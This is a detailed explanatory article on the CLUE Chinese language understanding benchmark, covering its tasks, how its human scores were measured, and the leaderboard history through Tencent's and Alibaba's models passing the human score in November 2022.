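# The CLUE leaderboard for Chinese language understanding: its human scores and the models that passed them

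## How the CLUE benchmark and its leaderboard worked

CLUE (Chinese Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine tests of how well a computer program interprets written Chinese. A volunteer group began building it in 2019 and opened a public leaderboard where companies and university laboratories could enter their language models and compare scores. Chinese technology companies competed for first place, and in November 2022 entries from Tencent and Alibaba passed the group's published score for human readers. Judging that result requires knowing what the tests involved, how models were scored, and that the tests changed over time.

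### From ChineseGLUE to CLUE

Natural language understanding (NLU) covers tasks in which a program must interpret text, such as classifying it or answering questions about it. A multi-task benchmark combines several such tasks and averages the results to summarise a range of skills in one number. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released the English benchmark GLUE in 2018, and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. The format suited the new pre-trained models, such as Google's BERT, which first learn from a large body of raw text. Developers then fine-tune them for a particular task by training them further on that task's labelled examples. Since one pre-trained model could be adapted to every task in the benchmark, the average gave a simple way to rank models.

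Chinese had no such bundle. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020), who describe the benchmark in *CLUE*, argue that researchers were testing on different datasets by different procedures, which made their results hard to compare. They also thought it unsafe to assume that English techniques would work for Chinese, which puts no spaces between words. One of their results supports this second point. XLNet-mid, a model that splits text with a tool common in English, found the exact answer in a Chinese passage 66.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the plain Chinese version of BERT.

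The first version was called ChineseGLUE. Yuqing Li reported its launch for the technology site Synced in October 2019 and described the builders as researchers and enthusiasts, including graduates of Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities. Only two of its nine original datasets, TNEWS and CMRC 2018, were among CLUE's final nine. The code repository under the new name dates from 22 November 2019, according to RepositoryStats' *CLUEbenchmark / CLUE*. *CLUE* (2020) came out as a preprint on 13 April 2020, and the conference version, with 32 authors, followed in December.

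The team invited task proposals and rejected some because they were ill-defined or were not NLU tasks. It wanted tasks that existing models had not solved, ideally including some that tested features specific to Chinese. Seven of the nine tasks came from existing datasets. The team created the other two, CLUEWSC2020 and CSL, because public Chinese data for classifying sentences were scarce.

### The nine tasks

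Each task has training examples, a development set for tuning, and a test set for scoring. Eight tasks use accuracy, the share of items on which the program gives the gold label, which is the answer the dataset treats as correct. CMRC 2018 uses exact match, which gives the program credit only if the text it copies from a passage is identical to a reference answer.

| Task | What the program must do | Test items (2020) | Metric |
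|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | Assign a headline from the news service TouTiao to one of 15 categories | 10,000 | Accuracy |
| IFLYTEK | Assign the description of an app to one of 119 categories | 2,600 | Accuracy |
| CLUEWSC2020 | Decide whether a pronoun in a passage of modern fiction refers to a given noun | 290 | Accuracy |
| AFQMC | Decide whether two customer-service questions mean the same | 3,861 | Accuracy |
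| CSL | Decide whether all the keywords shown with a scholarly abstract are genuine | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| OCNLI | Decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| CMRC 2018 | Copy the answer to a question out of a Wikipedia passage | 2,000 | Exact match |
| ChID | Choose the idiom that fits a blank from ten candidates | about 23,000 blanks | Accuracy |
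| C³ | Answer a multiple-choice question about a dialogue or text, taken from language exams | 3,892 | Accuracy |

The number of test questions in CMRC 2018 is uncertain. Xu and colleagues give about 4,900, while Hugging Face, which distributes CLUE's data to many users, lists 2,000 in *Update files from the datasets library (from 1.17.0)*.

A typical TNEWS item is a headline about whether readers would play the game Mini World if Minecraft disappeared, and its gold label is "games". In one CLUEWSC2020 item, the mobile phone by the pillow rings. The narrator finds this odd because the phone company cut off the line two months earlier over an unpaid bill, and now "it" is suddenly ringing. The task is to decide whether "it" refers to the phone, which it does. In a harder item, from the Hugging Face dataset card, someone carefully picks "them" out of an open wound full of gravel and splinters,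 and the correct answer is that "them" does not refer to the wound.

ChID tests four-character idioms. One item is a newspaper headline warning the Chinese Basketball Association not to ____ when it reforms the league. The candidates include idioms for chasing quick gains, spoiling a thing by overdoing it, and taking "the branch for the root", which is the correct answer. All three fit grammatically, so grammar alone does not settle the choice.

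### How the team removed easy items

The team filtered two of the datasets, TNEWS and IFLYTEK, to make them harder and widen the gaps between models' scores, so they are not natural samples of headlines and app descriptions. The filter was ALBERT-tiny, a model with about a twentieth of the parameters of the standard BERT. The team split each dataset into four parts, fine-tuned ALBERT-tiny on three and tested it on the fourth, repeating the process until each part had been used for testing. Items that were easy for ALBERT-tiny were candidates for removal. Before filtering IFLYTEK, the team dropped every category with fewer than ten examples, which cut the number of categories from 126 to 119.

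The filter removed many of the headlines that any competent program would get right, so a score of 60% on TNEWS does not mean that a model would misfile four in ten headlines on a news site. The filter probably also raised the share of doubtful labels, since a small model is unlikely to agree with a wrong gold label, and such items would tend to stay in. It had mixed results in separating the models. The best of the team's nine models beat ALBERT-tiny by only six points on TNEWS, 59.5% to 53.4%, but by fourteen on IFLYTEK.

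### From a model to a score

An entrant began with a pre-trained model and fine-tuned it separately for each task, so one entry usually meant nine versions of the same model. For their own baselines, Xu and colleagues did this three times per task and kept the run that did best on the development set. The entrant then ran each version on the test items, whose text was public but whose gold labels the organisers withheld, and uploaded the answer files. According to a copy of the project's 2020 README at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the entrant would then receive a score for each task and a final score. In a GitHub discussion, one user could not tell whether to submit a model or its results, and gave up; another later found the upload page and posted a sample submission.

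Teams fine-tuning a model could raise its score with engineering that had little to do with the model itself. Su Jianlin (2021) gives an example from ChID in *bert4keras in Hand, Baseline I Have*. In ChID, several blanks share the same ten candidate idioms, and no idiom is the answer to more than one blank. A program that fills each blank independently may use the same idiom twice. Su used an algorithm to pick the best combination without repeats, which raised accuracy by about 6% with no change to the model.

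The overall score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores. The 290 questions of CLUEWSC2020 count as much as the 10,000 headlines of TNEWS, so one pronoun question affects the overall score as much as about 34 headlines. Because CLUEWSC2020 has so few questions, a model that gets about 81% of them right has a standard error of about 2.3 points on the task from the choice of questions, which adds an error of about a quarter of a point to the overall average. For that reason alone, differences of a few tenths of a point between two entries deserve little trust.

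Entrants uploaded answers rather than models, so the team could not check how large a model was, what extra data it had been trained on, or whether the entrant had combined several models. To address this, the team gave a "certified" mark only to open-source models whose results it could reproduce. It is unclear whether the company entries of 2021 and 2022 carried the mark, but a company that kept its model private could not have qualified.

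### Rankings and versions

Besides the overall ranking, the CLUE site had separate rankings for classification and reading comprehension. In the 2020 README, the classification score is the average of six tasks, and the reading score is the average of CMRC 2018, ChID and C³. The same model can score quite differently on the two. The standard BERT, for example, scored 68.77 for classification and 72.71 for reading. A company's announcement that it came first on CLUE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ranking it meant.

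The tests changed as well. The first version of CLUE had a different inference task, CMNLI, whose sentences were translated from an English dataset. The translation is noticeable in one item on Hugging Face about "cream skimming", a business term for serving only the most profitable customers. The Chinese text renders it once as skim-reading cream and once as skimming the oil off it. In *OCNLI*, Hu, Richardson and colleagues built a replacement of about 56,000 sentence pairs, annotated by native speakers and made without any automatic translation. *AMBERT*, an August 2020 paper on another pre-trained model, still includes CMNLI among the nine tasks, but OCNLI had replaced it by the end of that year.

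CLUE next changed some of its test sets. Su noted in October 2021 that it had replaced those of TNEWS and CLUEWSC2020. The ChID and C³ test sets changed at the same time or later, and Hugging Face's software switched to files called "test1.1" for both. The C³ test shrank from 3,892 questions to 1,625, according to Hugging Face's *Add c3 data files*, while the ChID test grew from 3,231 entries (each with one or more blanks) to 3,447, according to *Add chid data files*. "CLUE 1.1" thus seems to mean the same nine tasks with new test data for at least some of them, and probably for these four. The team had good reason to replace the test data, since its first datasets came from public sources, where an entrant might find the answers, and the README had promised private test sets by the end of 2019.

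The standard BERT model stayed the same throughout, so its scores show how much these changes matter. It scored 79.69 on CMNLI and 72.20 on OCNLI, so replacing the first with the second lowered its nine-task average by about 0.8 points. Its CLUEWSC2020 score rose from 63.45 in the 2020 paper to 74.60 on the new test set, and its TNEWS score rose from 56.58 to 57.42, which together added 1.3 points to the average. The CLUEWSC2020 increase does not appear to be an error in the official figures, since BERT scored 73.85 on the new set in Su's own run, and another baseline, RoBERTa-wwm-ext-base, rose from 72.07 in the paper to 82.28 in Su's run.

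A rise of about a point between 2020 and 2022 may therefore have nothing to do with better models. Larger gains remain after the correction, but precise comparisons are valid only between entries scored on the same version of the test.

### The nine models of 2020

Xu and colleagues used nine publicly available pre-trained models as baselines. The table gives each model's overall average and its score on the small pronoun test.

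| Model | Average of nine tasks | CLUEWSC2020 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | 74.90 | 81.38 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 72.49 | 61.54 |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext-base | 71.17 | 72.07 |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.01 | 62.44 |
| BERT-wwm-ext-base | 70.27 | 62.41 |
| ERNIE-base | 69.72 | 63.44 |
| BERT-base | 69.20 | 63.45 |
| XLNet-mid | 68.58 | 61.04 |
| ALBERT-tiny | 56.01 | 63.38 |

Larger models did better, as did models pre-trained on more text and models that used whole word masking, marked by "wwm" in their names. Models of this family learn in pre-training by guessing hidden characters. Whole word masking hides all the characters of a word together, so the model cannot complete a half-visible word.

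RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large finished first, 2.4 points ahead of ALBERT-xxlarge, but 2.2 of those points came from CLUEWSC2020, a yes-or-no pronoun test. On the other eight tasks the two models were almost level, averaging 74.1 and 73.9. Seven of the nine models, including the tiny one, scored between 61% and 64% on the pronoun test, which suggests that they had learned little more than which answer was more common.

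The bottom of the table is uncertain too. The paper lists ALBERT-tiny at 31.86 on C³, not far above the score for guessing among four options, while the README lists it at 50.26. With the higher score, its average would be about 58. With either score, it trailed far behind on reading comprehension, and on ChID it scored 43.5% against BERT-base's 82.0%, although it lost only a few points on several of the classification tasks.

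Even the best of the nine stood about ten points below the human average that the paper published alongside them.

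## How the human scores were measured

Xu and colleagues published a human average of 85.09 in 2020. The CLUE team measured five of the nine task scores in that average. The other four came from the papers that introduced the datasets, and those papers used different methods.

### The five scores from the CLUE team

For TNEWS, IFLYTEK, CLUEWSC2020, AFQMC and CSL, three annotators first practised on 30 to 50 items from the development set. They compared their labels with the gold labels and discussed their mistakes until they felt confident. Then they labelled 100 randomly chosen test items per task. The team scored their majority vote on each item against the gold labels.

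The practice round loosely copies the procedure in *SuperGLUE* (2019). The SuperGLUE team used five paid crowd workers per item and admitted only people who had scored at or above the median in practice, while Xu and colleagues used three annotators and mention no cut-off. An earlier version of their paper also describes a trial without practice, in which annotators saw only the instructions and a few labelled examples, and calls the results "not very satisfactory".

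Thirty to fifty practice items are still very few for a task with many categories. They average two or three examples for each of the 15 TNEWS categories and less than one for each of the 119 in IFLYTEK. The models trained on 53,300 headlines for TNEWS and 12,100 app descriptions for IFLYTEK. Three annotators can also choose three different categories, which leaves no majority, and the paper gives no rule for such items.

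### The four scores from other papers

The method used for the OCNLI score is the closest to the CLUE team's. Hu and colleagues recruited five undergraduates who had not worked on the dataset. The students labelled 20 practice examples, read the answers with explanations, and then labelled 300 test items. Their majority vote matched the gold label 90.3% of the time. For two items with no majority, the researchers entered "neutral", the most common label. Five linguistics PhDs did the same exercise and scored 89.3%. The researchers kept the undergraduates' figure because the linguists already knew the task from their own work.

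The human score for CMRC 2018 came from the dataset's reference answers rather than from a separate test. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018, *A Span-Extraction Dataset for Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension*) had three answers to every test question, one from the person who wrote the question and two from annotators who could not see the first answer. They treated each answer in turn as the human attempt, compared it with the other two, and averaged the results to get 92.4%. This method probably understates human performance slightly, because each human answer could match only two references, while a model's answer can match any of three.

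For *ChID*, Zheng, Huang and Sun (2019) hired three first- or second-year university students to fill the blanks in 200 test passages. They reported the students' mean accuracy, 87.1%, instead of a majority vote. The students chose among seven idioms for each blank, whereas CLUE's version offers ten. They scored 97.6% when none of the wrong idioms resembled the answer and 82.2% when all of them did, so their score on CLUE's version could easily differ from 87.1% by a few points.

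The C³ score is the least well documented. *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports 96.0% on a sample of apparently 300 test questions, with 98.7% on dialogues and 93.3% on other texts. It does not report how many people answered or who they were. The questions come from exams for second-language learners, so a fluent reader should find most of them easy. The human score in *ExpMRC* (2021), a later benchmark that reuses C³, is the average of three annotators' results on 100 random questions.

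The CLUE average therefore mixes majority-vote scores with mean individual scores. On the team's own five tasks, the majority vote beat the annotators' mean score by 3.6 points on average. A majority vote might have raised the human score on ChID too.

### The gaps between people and models

The table sets each human score beside that of RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large, the best of the 2020 models overall.

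| Task | Source of the human score | Human | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C³ | Unstated number of readers, about 300 questions | 96.0 | 72.3 | 23.7 |
| CLUEWSC2020 | Majority of 3, 100 items | 98.0 | 81.4 | 16.6 |
| CMRC 2018 | Reference answers compared with one another | 92.4 | 76.6 | 15.8 |
| TNEWS | Majority of 3, 100 items | 71.0 | 58.6 | 12.4 |
| OCNLI | Majority of 5, 300 items | 90.3 | 78.2 | 12.1 |
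| AFQMC | Majority of 3, 100 items | 81.0 | 76.5 | 4.5 |
| IFLYTEK | Majority of 3, 100 items | 66.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| CSL | Majority of 3, 100 items | 84.0 | 82.1 | 1.9 |
| ChID | Mean of 3, 200 passages | 87.1 | 85.4 | 1.7 |
| Average | | 85.1 | 74.9 | 10.2 |

C³, CLUEWSC2020 and CMRC 2018 account for about 60% of the total gap. People made almost no mistakes on the pronouns of CLUEWSC2020 and few on the exam questions of C³, so these two gaps reflect real errors by the model. The CMRC 2018 gap partly reflects differences over where an answer begins and ends. For a question about a Sherlock Holmes story in a harder companion set, one reference answer stops at a wife's fear that her husband would reject a mixed-race child, while another adds that she therefore dared not tell him the truth. Both are good answers, but exact match counts them as different. Cui and colleagues also scored answers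 by F1, which gives credit for partial overlap. The standard BERT model trailed people by 24.6 points on exact match but only 11.9 on F1.

At the other end of the table, the gaps on CSL, AFQMC, IFLYTEK and ChID are small enough that the choice of items could have produced them. A score of 84% on 100 items has a standard error of 3.7 points, about twice the CSL gap, and another 2020 model, ALBERT-xxlarge, came within 0.4 points of the human score on CSL. The best models of 2020 were therefore already about level with the published human score on four of the nine tasks.

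### Why the annotators disagreed

Matching the human score means little if people differ widely. On IFLYTEK, the three annotators scored 54%, 80% and 50%. Their majority vote scored 66%, well below the best annotator, because two weaker annotators can outvote a stronger one. On CSL, a yes-or-no task where guessing would give about 50%, they scored 93%, 80% and 67%. Differences this large are not due to chance in the choice of 100 items.

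Xu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of CSL to its technical vocabulary. The false keywords all come from the abstract, so an annotator has to judge which terms matter in an unfamiliar field. The team suggests that IFLYTEK and TNEWS are hard because they have so many categories, and found TNEWS surprisingly hard for both people and models. A TNEWS headline may also belong equally to finance and technology, but the dataset has only one gold label for it, so an annotator who picks the other reasonable category is marked wrong.

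Labels of this kind probably lower human scores more than model scores, because a model can learn from thousands of examples which of two reasonable answers is labeled correct. Nangia and Bowman (2019, *Human vs. Muppet*) found signs of this when they measured human performance on GLUE. On a task that asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT scored 89.3% after training on 364,000 examples, while their annotators scored 80.4% after training on 20. Nangia and Bowman themselves struggled to write short instructions that matched the labels.

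They then looked only at items on which all five annotators agreed, which should remove many of the unclear ones. Across GLUE, the human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. BERT's score also rose by three points, so some of the remaining items were easier. When they limited BERT to 500 training examples per task, its average fell from 80.5 to 68.5. A fully trained model thus gains an advantage from practice with the dataset, and much the same must hold for TNEWS, IFLYTEK and AFQMC.

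### How far the average could move

Xu and colleagues published each annotator's scores, so readers can recalculate the average under other rules. The four borrowed scores add up to 365.8 and the majority-vote scores on the other five tasks add up to 400, so the published average is (400 + 365.8) / 9 = 85.09.

| Score used on the five tasks | Sum over the five | Nine-task average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean annotator | 382 | 83.1 |
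| Majority vote | 400 | 85.1 |
| Best annotator on each task | 426 | 88.0 |

The top figure favours humans because it uses the best annotator, chosen after the results were known, and so reflects luck as well as skill. The bottom figure still includes a majority vote for OCNLI. A single OCNLI labeller agreed with the gold label about 87% of the time, and using that figure would lower the average to about 82.7. The data do not determine whether "human performance" should mean that of an average reader, a small committee or a talented reader, and the scores for these three standards span almost five points.

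The choice of test items adds uncertainty of its own. If pᵢ is the human score on task i, written as a fraction, the standard error that the five samples of 100 items give to the nine-task average is

SE = (1/9) × √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / 100 )

where the sum runs over the five tasks. With scores of 0.71, 0.66, 0.98, 0.81 and 0.84, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.738 and the standard error is 0.95 points. Samples of the same size could thus plausibly have put the average anywhere from about 83.2 to 87.0. Including the borrowed scores raises the standard error only slightly, to about 1.0.

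The formula treats the annotators as fixed and the gold labels as correct. Three other people might have produced quite different scores, especially on IFLYTEK and CSL. Judging roughly from the spread on those two tasks, the choice of annotators alone gives the mean-annotator average a standard error of about 1.3 points, more than the choice of items does. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only three people. Wrong gold labels would lower the human score no matter how many items the annotators labelled.

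### From 85.09 to 86.678

The human score on the leaderboard in November 2022 was 86.678, not 85.09, according to Qu's *Tencent and Alibaba’s AI models understand Chinese better than humans*, an article for the South China Morning Post. With nine equally weighted tasks, the difference equals 14.3 points on a single task.

Nearly all of the 14.3-point difference comes from IFLYTEK. An earlier version of the paper by Xu and colleagues covers eight tasks, without OCNLI, and lists the same human scores as the final version except for IFLYTEK, which is 80 instead of 66. The remaining 0.3 points appear in the earlier version too, where the printed human average, 86.23, is slightly higher than the average of the eight listed scores. A total of 689.8 would produce the printed average. Adding 90.3 for OCNLI and dividing by nine gives 86.678, the leaderboard's average, so the leaderboard almost certainly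 used the older scores with OCNLI added. An IFLYTEK score of 80.3 would explain both averages, though the extra 0.3 could belong to another task.

Neither version explains why the IFLYTEK score fell. The best of the three annotators also scored 80, the old figure, so the team may first have entered that person's result and later replaced it with the majority vote, but this is a guess. If 66 is the correct figure, the human score on the leaderboard was 1.6 points too high, and models had to beat a higher score than the one in the published study.

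The match with the 2020 figures also suggests that the team did not retest people after replacing some of the test sets. The new CLUEWSC2020 questions had raised the standard BERT model's score on that task by 11 points. The human score was already 98%, so it could have risen by two points at most.

### What a cheap estimate is good for

Nangia and Bowman wanted to know whether GLUE still left models room to improve. They collected five labels per item on up to 500 items per task, and called the resulting human average of 87.1 a conservative estimate because better-trained people could probably beat it. A rough figure is enough to answer that question. CLUE's best model in 2020 was about ten standard errors below the human average, and 8.2 points below even the mean-annotator version. Establishing this took 1,500 test labels. Having three people label all five test sets in full would have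 produced about 59,000, a lot of work for a volunteer project just to confirm that models had much room to improve.

A rough human score is much less useful for judging whether a model has passed human performance. The top entry in November 2022 beat the human score by 0.24 points, about a quarter of the standard error from the choice of items.

Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found similar weaknesses behind claims that models had beaten people on SuperGLUE and on SQuAD, an English reading test. They consider the most glaring fault to be that people usually answer a small part of the test set while models answer all of it. CLUE has the same fault, since its annotators labelled only 1% of the TNEWS test set. But a random sample makes a human score less precise without biasing it. Too little training for annotators and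 errors in the gold labels are more serious, because they tend to lower the human score. In one SuperGLUE item that Tedeschi and colleagues found, "mass of the object" counts as a correct answer and "the object's mass" as a wrong one. They conclude that the evidence does not show whether models are better than people at these tasks.

Their remedy is to train and pay annotators properly, publish their individual answers, and report who they were and how they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models, similarly requires the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Xu and colleagues report the number of annotators, the practice they had and each one's scores, which is more than Sun and colleagues provide for C³. They leave out the annotators'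 education and pay, and whether they could look things up. Being able to look things up could matter a good deal on CSL, where an annotator who could search for an unfamiliar term might have scored much closer to 93% than to 67%.

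## The leaderboard record from 2020 to 2022

The best model of 2020 trailed the published human average by ten points. Companies' models had nearly closed that gap by the summer of 2021, but took over a year more to pass the human score on the leaderboard. Some leaders and dates are missing from the available papers, company announcements and press reports.

### Leaders on the overall ranking

The fullest record of the leaderboard in 2021 is *Mengzi* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a technical report from the Beijing company Langboat. It lists test scores on every task for Langboat's entry and four rivals. The 2021 figures below are averages of those task scores.

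| Date | Entry | Entrant | Overall score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | CLUE team's baseline | 74.90 | Best of nine baselines |
| By October 2021 | Pangu | Huawei | 83.02 | Behind Mengzi |
| By October 2021 | BERTSG | Not named | 83.59 | Behind Mengzi |
| By October 2021 | Motian | Not named | 83.95 | Behind Mengzi |
| By October 2021 | ShenZhou | Not named | 84.77 | Behind Mengzi |
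| About July to October 2021 | Mengzi | Langboat | 85.20 | First |
| November 2022 | Hunyuan | Tencent | 86.918 | First |
| November 2022 | AliceMind | Alibaba | 86.685 | Second |

Langboat wrote in mid-October 2021 that its model had led for over three months, so its lead began by early July. The four rivals may each have held first place before that, but Zhang and colleagues give no dates for them.

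The leaderboard's Pangu entry appears to have been PanGu-α, but it may have been a related Huawei model. Zhang and colleagues describe Pangu as a model with 200 billion parameters and cite the PanGu-α paper. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) attributes PanGu-α to Huawei and three partners and dates it to 26 April 2021, but does not mention a CLUE result for it.

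Motian and ShenZhou have identical scores, to two decimal places, on all three reading tasks. Two independent models would be unlikely to match this closely. Entrants uploaded answer files, so one team may have entered twice and reused its reading answers. A copying error in Langboat's table would also explain the match.

The 2021 and 2022 scores come from different versions of the benchmark. In 2021 the leaderboard still scored entries on CMNLI, the translated inference task, although the CLUE paper had already replaced it with OCNLI. The human average displayed in November 2022 matches a task list that includes OCNLI, so the leaderboard had probably switched by then. The switch lowered the standard BERT model's score by 0.8 points, so Hunyuan's true advantage over Mengzi may be larger than the 1.7 points in the table. The new test data could have made the advantage larger or smaller.

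### Leaders on the classification ranking

| Date | Entry | Entrant | Classification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PLUG | Alibaba | Not given |
| Undated, probably 2022 | Hunyuan | Tencent | 80.888 |

Ding and Xiao say that PLUG, which Alibaba released on 19 April 2021, set a new best result on CLUE, but they do not say on which ranking. Alibaba's model page, *PLUG*, refers to the classification benchmark as it stood on 20 April. There is no good evidence that PLUG ever led the overall ranking.

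Tencent called Hunyuan's score of 80.888 a historical high for the classification ranking, according to a summary of its announcement. But ShenZhou's six classification scores in Langboat's table average 82.45, and Mengzi's average 82.41. Hunyuan's entry probably dates from 2022, in which case the record must refer only to the revised tests. Hunyuan's score was also below the human average on the six tasks, which is 81.7 with the human scores in the 2020 paper and about 84 with the older set that the leaderboard apparently used.

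Hunyuan's classification score of 80.888 cannot come from the same submission as its later overall score of 86.918. That would require an average of 99% on the three reading tasks, where humans average about 92%. Tencent must have submitted at least twice and improved its classification results in between.

### What raised Mengzi's score

Size does not explain Mengzi's lead. Langboat's table lists Pangu at 200 billion parameters, BERTSG and ShenZhou at about 10 billion, and Motian and Mengzi at about one billion. Pangu, the largest, had the lowest score of the five. Mengzi may be even smaller than the table shows, since Zhang and colleagues say it follows the large configuration of RoBERTa, which has about 355 million parameters.

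Langboat pre-trained its models on 300 gigabytes of text from Chinese Wikipedia, news and web pages. It trained them to predict hidden characters, label parts of speech and names, and judge whether two sentences were in the right order. It also used a method called "dynamic gradient correction" that was meant to offset the damage that hiding characters does to a sentence, but the report leaves the details of how the method works to a later version.

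The small version of Mengzi, which has 103 million parameters, shows the benefit of this pre-training most clearly. It averaged 75.9 on the development sets, against 72.2 for a RoBERTa model of about the same size. More than half of that difference came from the pronoun task, CLUEWSC2020, where Mengzi scored 87.5 and RoBERTa 67.2. The average gain on the other eight tasks was 1.6 points, and Mengzi was slightly worse on IFLYTEK, despite the claim in the Mengzi report that it improved on every task.

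Fine-tuning added more. Zhang and colleagues write that these methods "mainly aim for competing on the leaderboard", and they tested them on the large model:

- **Knowledge distillation.** They first trained a teacher model on the task, then trained a second model to match the teacher's internal representations as well as the gold labels. This raised the development score on CMRC 2018 from 81.4 to 82.6 and on C³ from 75.2 to 77.1.
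- **Transfer learning.** They started from a model already fine-tuned on a related task. For C³ they used one trained on CMNLI, which added 0.2 points.
- **Choice smoothing.** The model learned both to pick the best option and to judge each option separately as right or wrong. The gains were 0.5 points on C³ and 0.2 on ChID.
- **Adversarial training.** They slightly disturbed the numerical representation of the input and penalised the model if its output changed much. ChID rose by 0.9 points.
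- **Extra data.** For ChID they collected more sentences containing each idiom, which added 1.7 points. For CMRC 2018 they added two other reading datasets, one of them translated from English, and gained 2.7.

These steps account for only part of the leaderboard result. With all the listed methods, the large model scored 77.8 on the C³ development set, but the leaderboard entry scored 92.4 on the test set. On ChID, the corresponding scores were 88.4 and 96.0. Choosing the idioms jointly, so that none repeats, could explain most of the ChID difference, since Su gained about 6% that way. Langboat's report does not explain the difference of almost 15 points on C³. It attributes the development results to single models and the leaderboard results to "large models with enhancements", so Langboat may have combined several models, but the report does not say so.

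The table compares Mengzi with the best model of 2020 on the eight tasks they share.

| Task | Best 2020 model | Mengzi, 2021 | Gain | Published human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C³ | 72.32 | 92.39 | 20.07 | 96.0 |
| TNEWS | 58.61 | 75.06 | 16.45 | 71.0 |
| CLUEWSC2020 | 81.38 | 96.55 | 15.17 | 98.0 |
| ChID | 85.37 | 96.00 | 10.63 | 87.1 |
| CSL | 82.13 | 89.87 | 7.74 | 84.0 |
| CMRC 2018 | 76.58 | 83.95 | 7.37 | 92.4 |
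| AFQMC | 76.55 | 81.79 | 5.24 | 81.0 |
| IFLYTEK | 62.98 | 65.08 | 2.10 | 66.0 |

The TNEWS gain is the hardest to attribute to better language understanding. Every 2020 baseline scored below 60, and so did Langboat's small model on the development set. All five leaderboard entries from 2021 scored between 72 and 75, above the human score, even though many headlines fit two categories. On IFLYTEK, the other task with many categories, the same five entries beat the best 2020 score by only two to five points.

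One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues took the headlines from a public dataset on GitHub. A team that added this dataset to its training data would have trained on test headlines, perhaps without noticing. Some entrants may also have made better use of the keywords that TNEWS supplies with the headlines. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The CLUE team later replaced the test sets for both TNEWS and the pronoun task. For the pronoun task, Langboat had used an earlier version of the dataset as extra training data, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention checking that version for overlap with the test questions.

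### What Tencent and Alibaba disclosed

Tencent published a technical account of HunYuan-NLP 1T, which it says topped CLUE. A summary of that account gives neither the score nor the date, but this is probably the model behind the November 2022 entry. Tencent put its size at a trillion parameters. That count is not comparable with a conventional model's because HunYuan-NLP 1T is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. Tencent found that 1,536 experts gave the best trade-off at this size.

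Most of the methods in the summary reduce the computation needed for training. Tencent trained the model on simpler material before harder material, and reused some intermediate results to halve the computation without losing performance. These savings may have allowed a larger model or a longer training run, but they do not show why the CLUE score rose. The summary does not report the scores for each task, the fine-tuning methods or whether Tencent used several models together.

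Alibaba was more open about PLUG than about its 2022 entry, and outsiders could apply to download the model. PLUG has 27 billion parameters. Its developers first trained it as a model that only reads text, then as one that also generates it. According to Ding and Xiao, Alibaba had planned to train PLUG for 120 days on 128 Nvidia A100 chips but trained it for only 35 days before it set its CLUE record.

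Alibaba uses the name AliceMind for a family of models that includes PLUG, so the name does not show which model was behind the November 2022 entry. Coverage of the result does not give the entry's size, training data or task scores. Langboat's report also has gaps, but it disclosed more than either of the larger companies did. Langboat released four small models, but not its leaderboard entry.

### The crossing of November 2022

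On a Monday in November 2022, the CLUE website listed Hunyuan first with 86.918 and AliceMind second with 86.685. The human score of 86.678 was third, followed by models from the phone maker OPPO and the delivery company Meituan. Qu reported that no model had previously beaten the human score on CLUE.

Alibaba Cloud had published an article about the result the previous Friday. It said that the top entries "had never surpassed humans until now" and that the model's understanding of Chinese had "reached a new level". By Monday Tencent's Hunyuan was ahead. It may have taken the lead over the weekend, or it may already have been ahead when Alibaba Cloud published its article. Qu's article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, as the article states. Its headline said that the two models "understand Chinese better than humans", a much broader claim than the scores support.

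AliceMind's lead over the human score was 0.007 points. On a pronoun test of 290 questions, one more right answer raises the nine-task average by 0.038 points, over five times as much. The leaderboard apparently still used a test of that size in 2021, since Mengzi's 96.55% is 280 right answers out of 290 and the other four entries' scores also match whole numbers of right answers. The replacement test probably has a different size, because the 73.85% that Su reported on it does not fit 290 questions. It would need about 1,600 questions for one answer to be worth as little as AliceMind's lead. The revised C³ test has 1,625 questions, so one more right answer on it raises the average by about the same amount as that lead.

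Hunyuan's lead of 0.24 points is larger, but still only about a quarter of the standard error of the human score. The models' scores also have sampling error. Assuming the test sizes of 2020 and accuracies like Mengzi's, the choice of questions gives a model's average a standard error of roughly 0.2 points, which is about the gap between Hunyuan and AliceMind. Some of this error cancels when the two are compared, because they answered the same questions. How much cancels depends on their individual answers, which the companies did not publish.

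When models passed the human average depends on which human score is used for IFLYTEK. Hunyuan would have led by 1.8 points and AliceMind by 1.6 against the human average of 85.09 in the 2020 paper, but by that standard models may have passed people more than a year earlier. Mengzi averaged 85.1 in 2021 on the eight tasks other than inference, which is left out because it changed. The human average on those eight is 84.4 with the paper's IFLYTEK score of 66, and 86.2 with the older score of about 80 that the leaderboard seems to have kept.

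This earlier crossing is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues say that their CMRC 2018 scores average exact match with the more lenient F1. If that applies to Mengzi's test score, its exact-match result was lower, perhaps too low to pass the human score. The crossing could therefore have happened in 2021 or 2022, although Alibaba Cloud was right about the human score that the leaderboard displayed.

### What companies gained from first place

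After reporting the ranking, Tencent said in its announcement that Hunyuan already served WeChat Search and the company's advertising business, where it improved search and ad recommendations, and that more uses would follow. However, these products probably did not run the same model that earned the score. Tencent's technical account describes tools that compress a large model into a smaller, faster one for everyday use, and the compressed version may not perform as well on CLUE.

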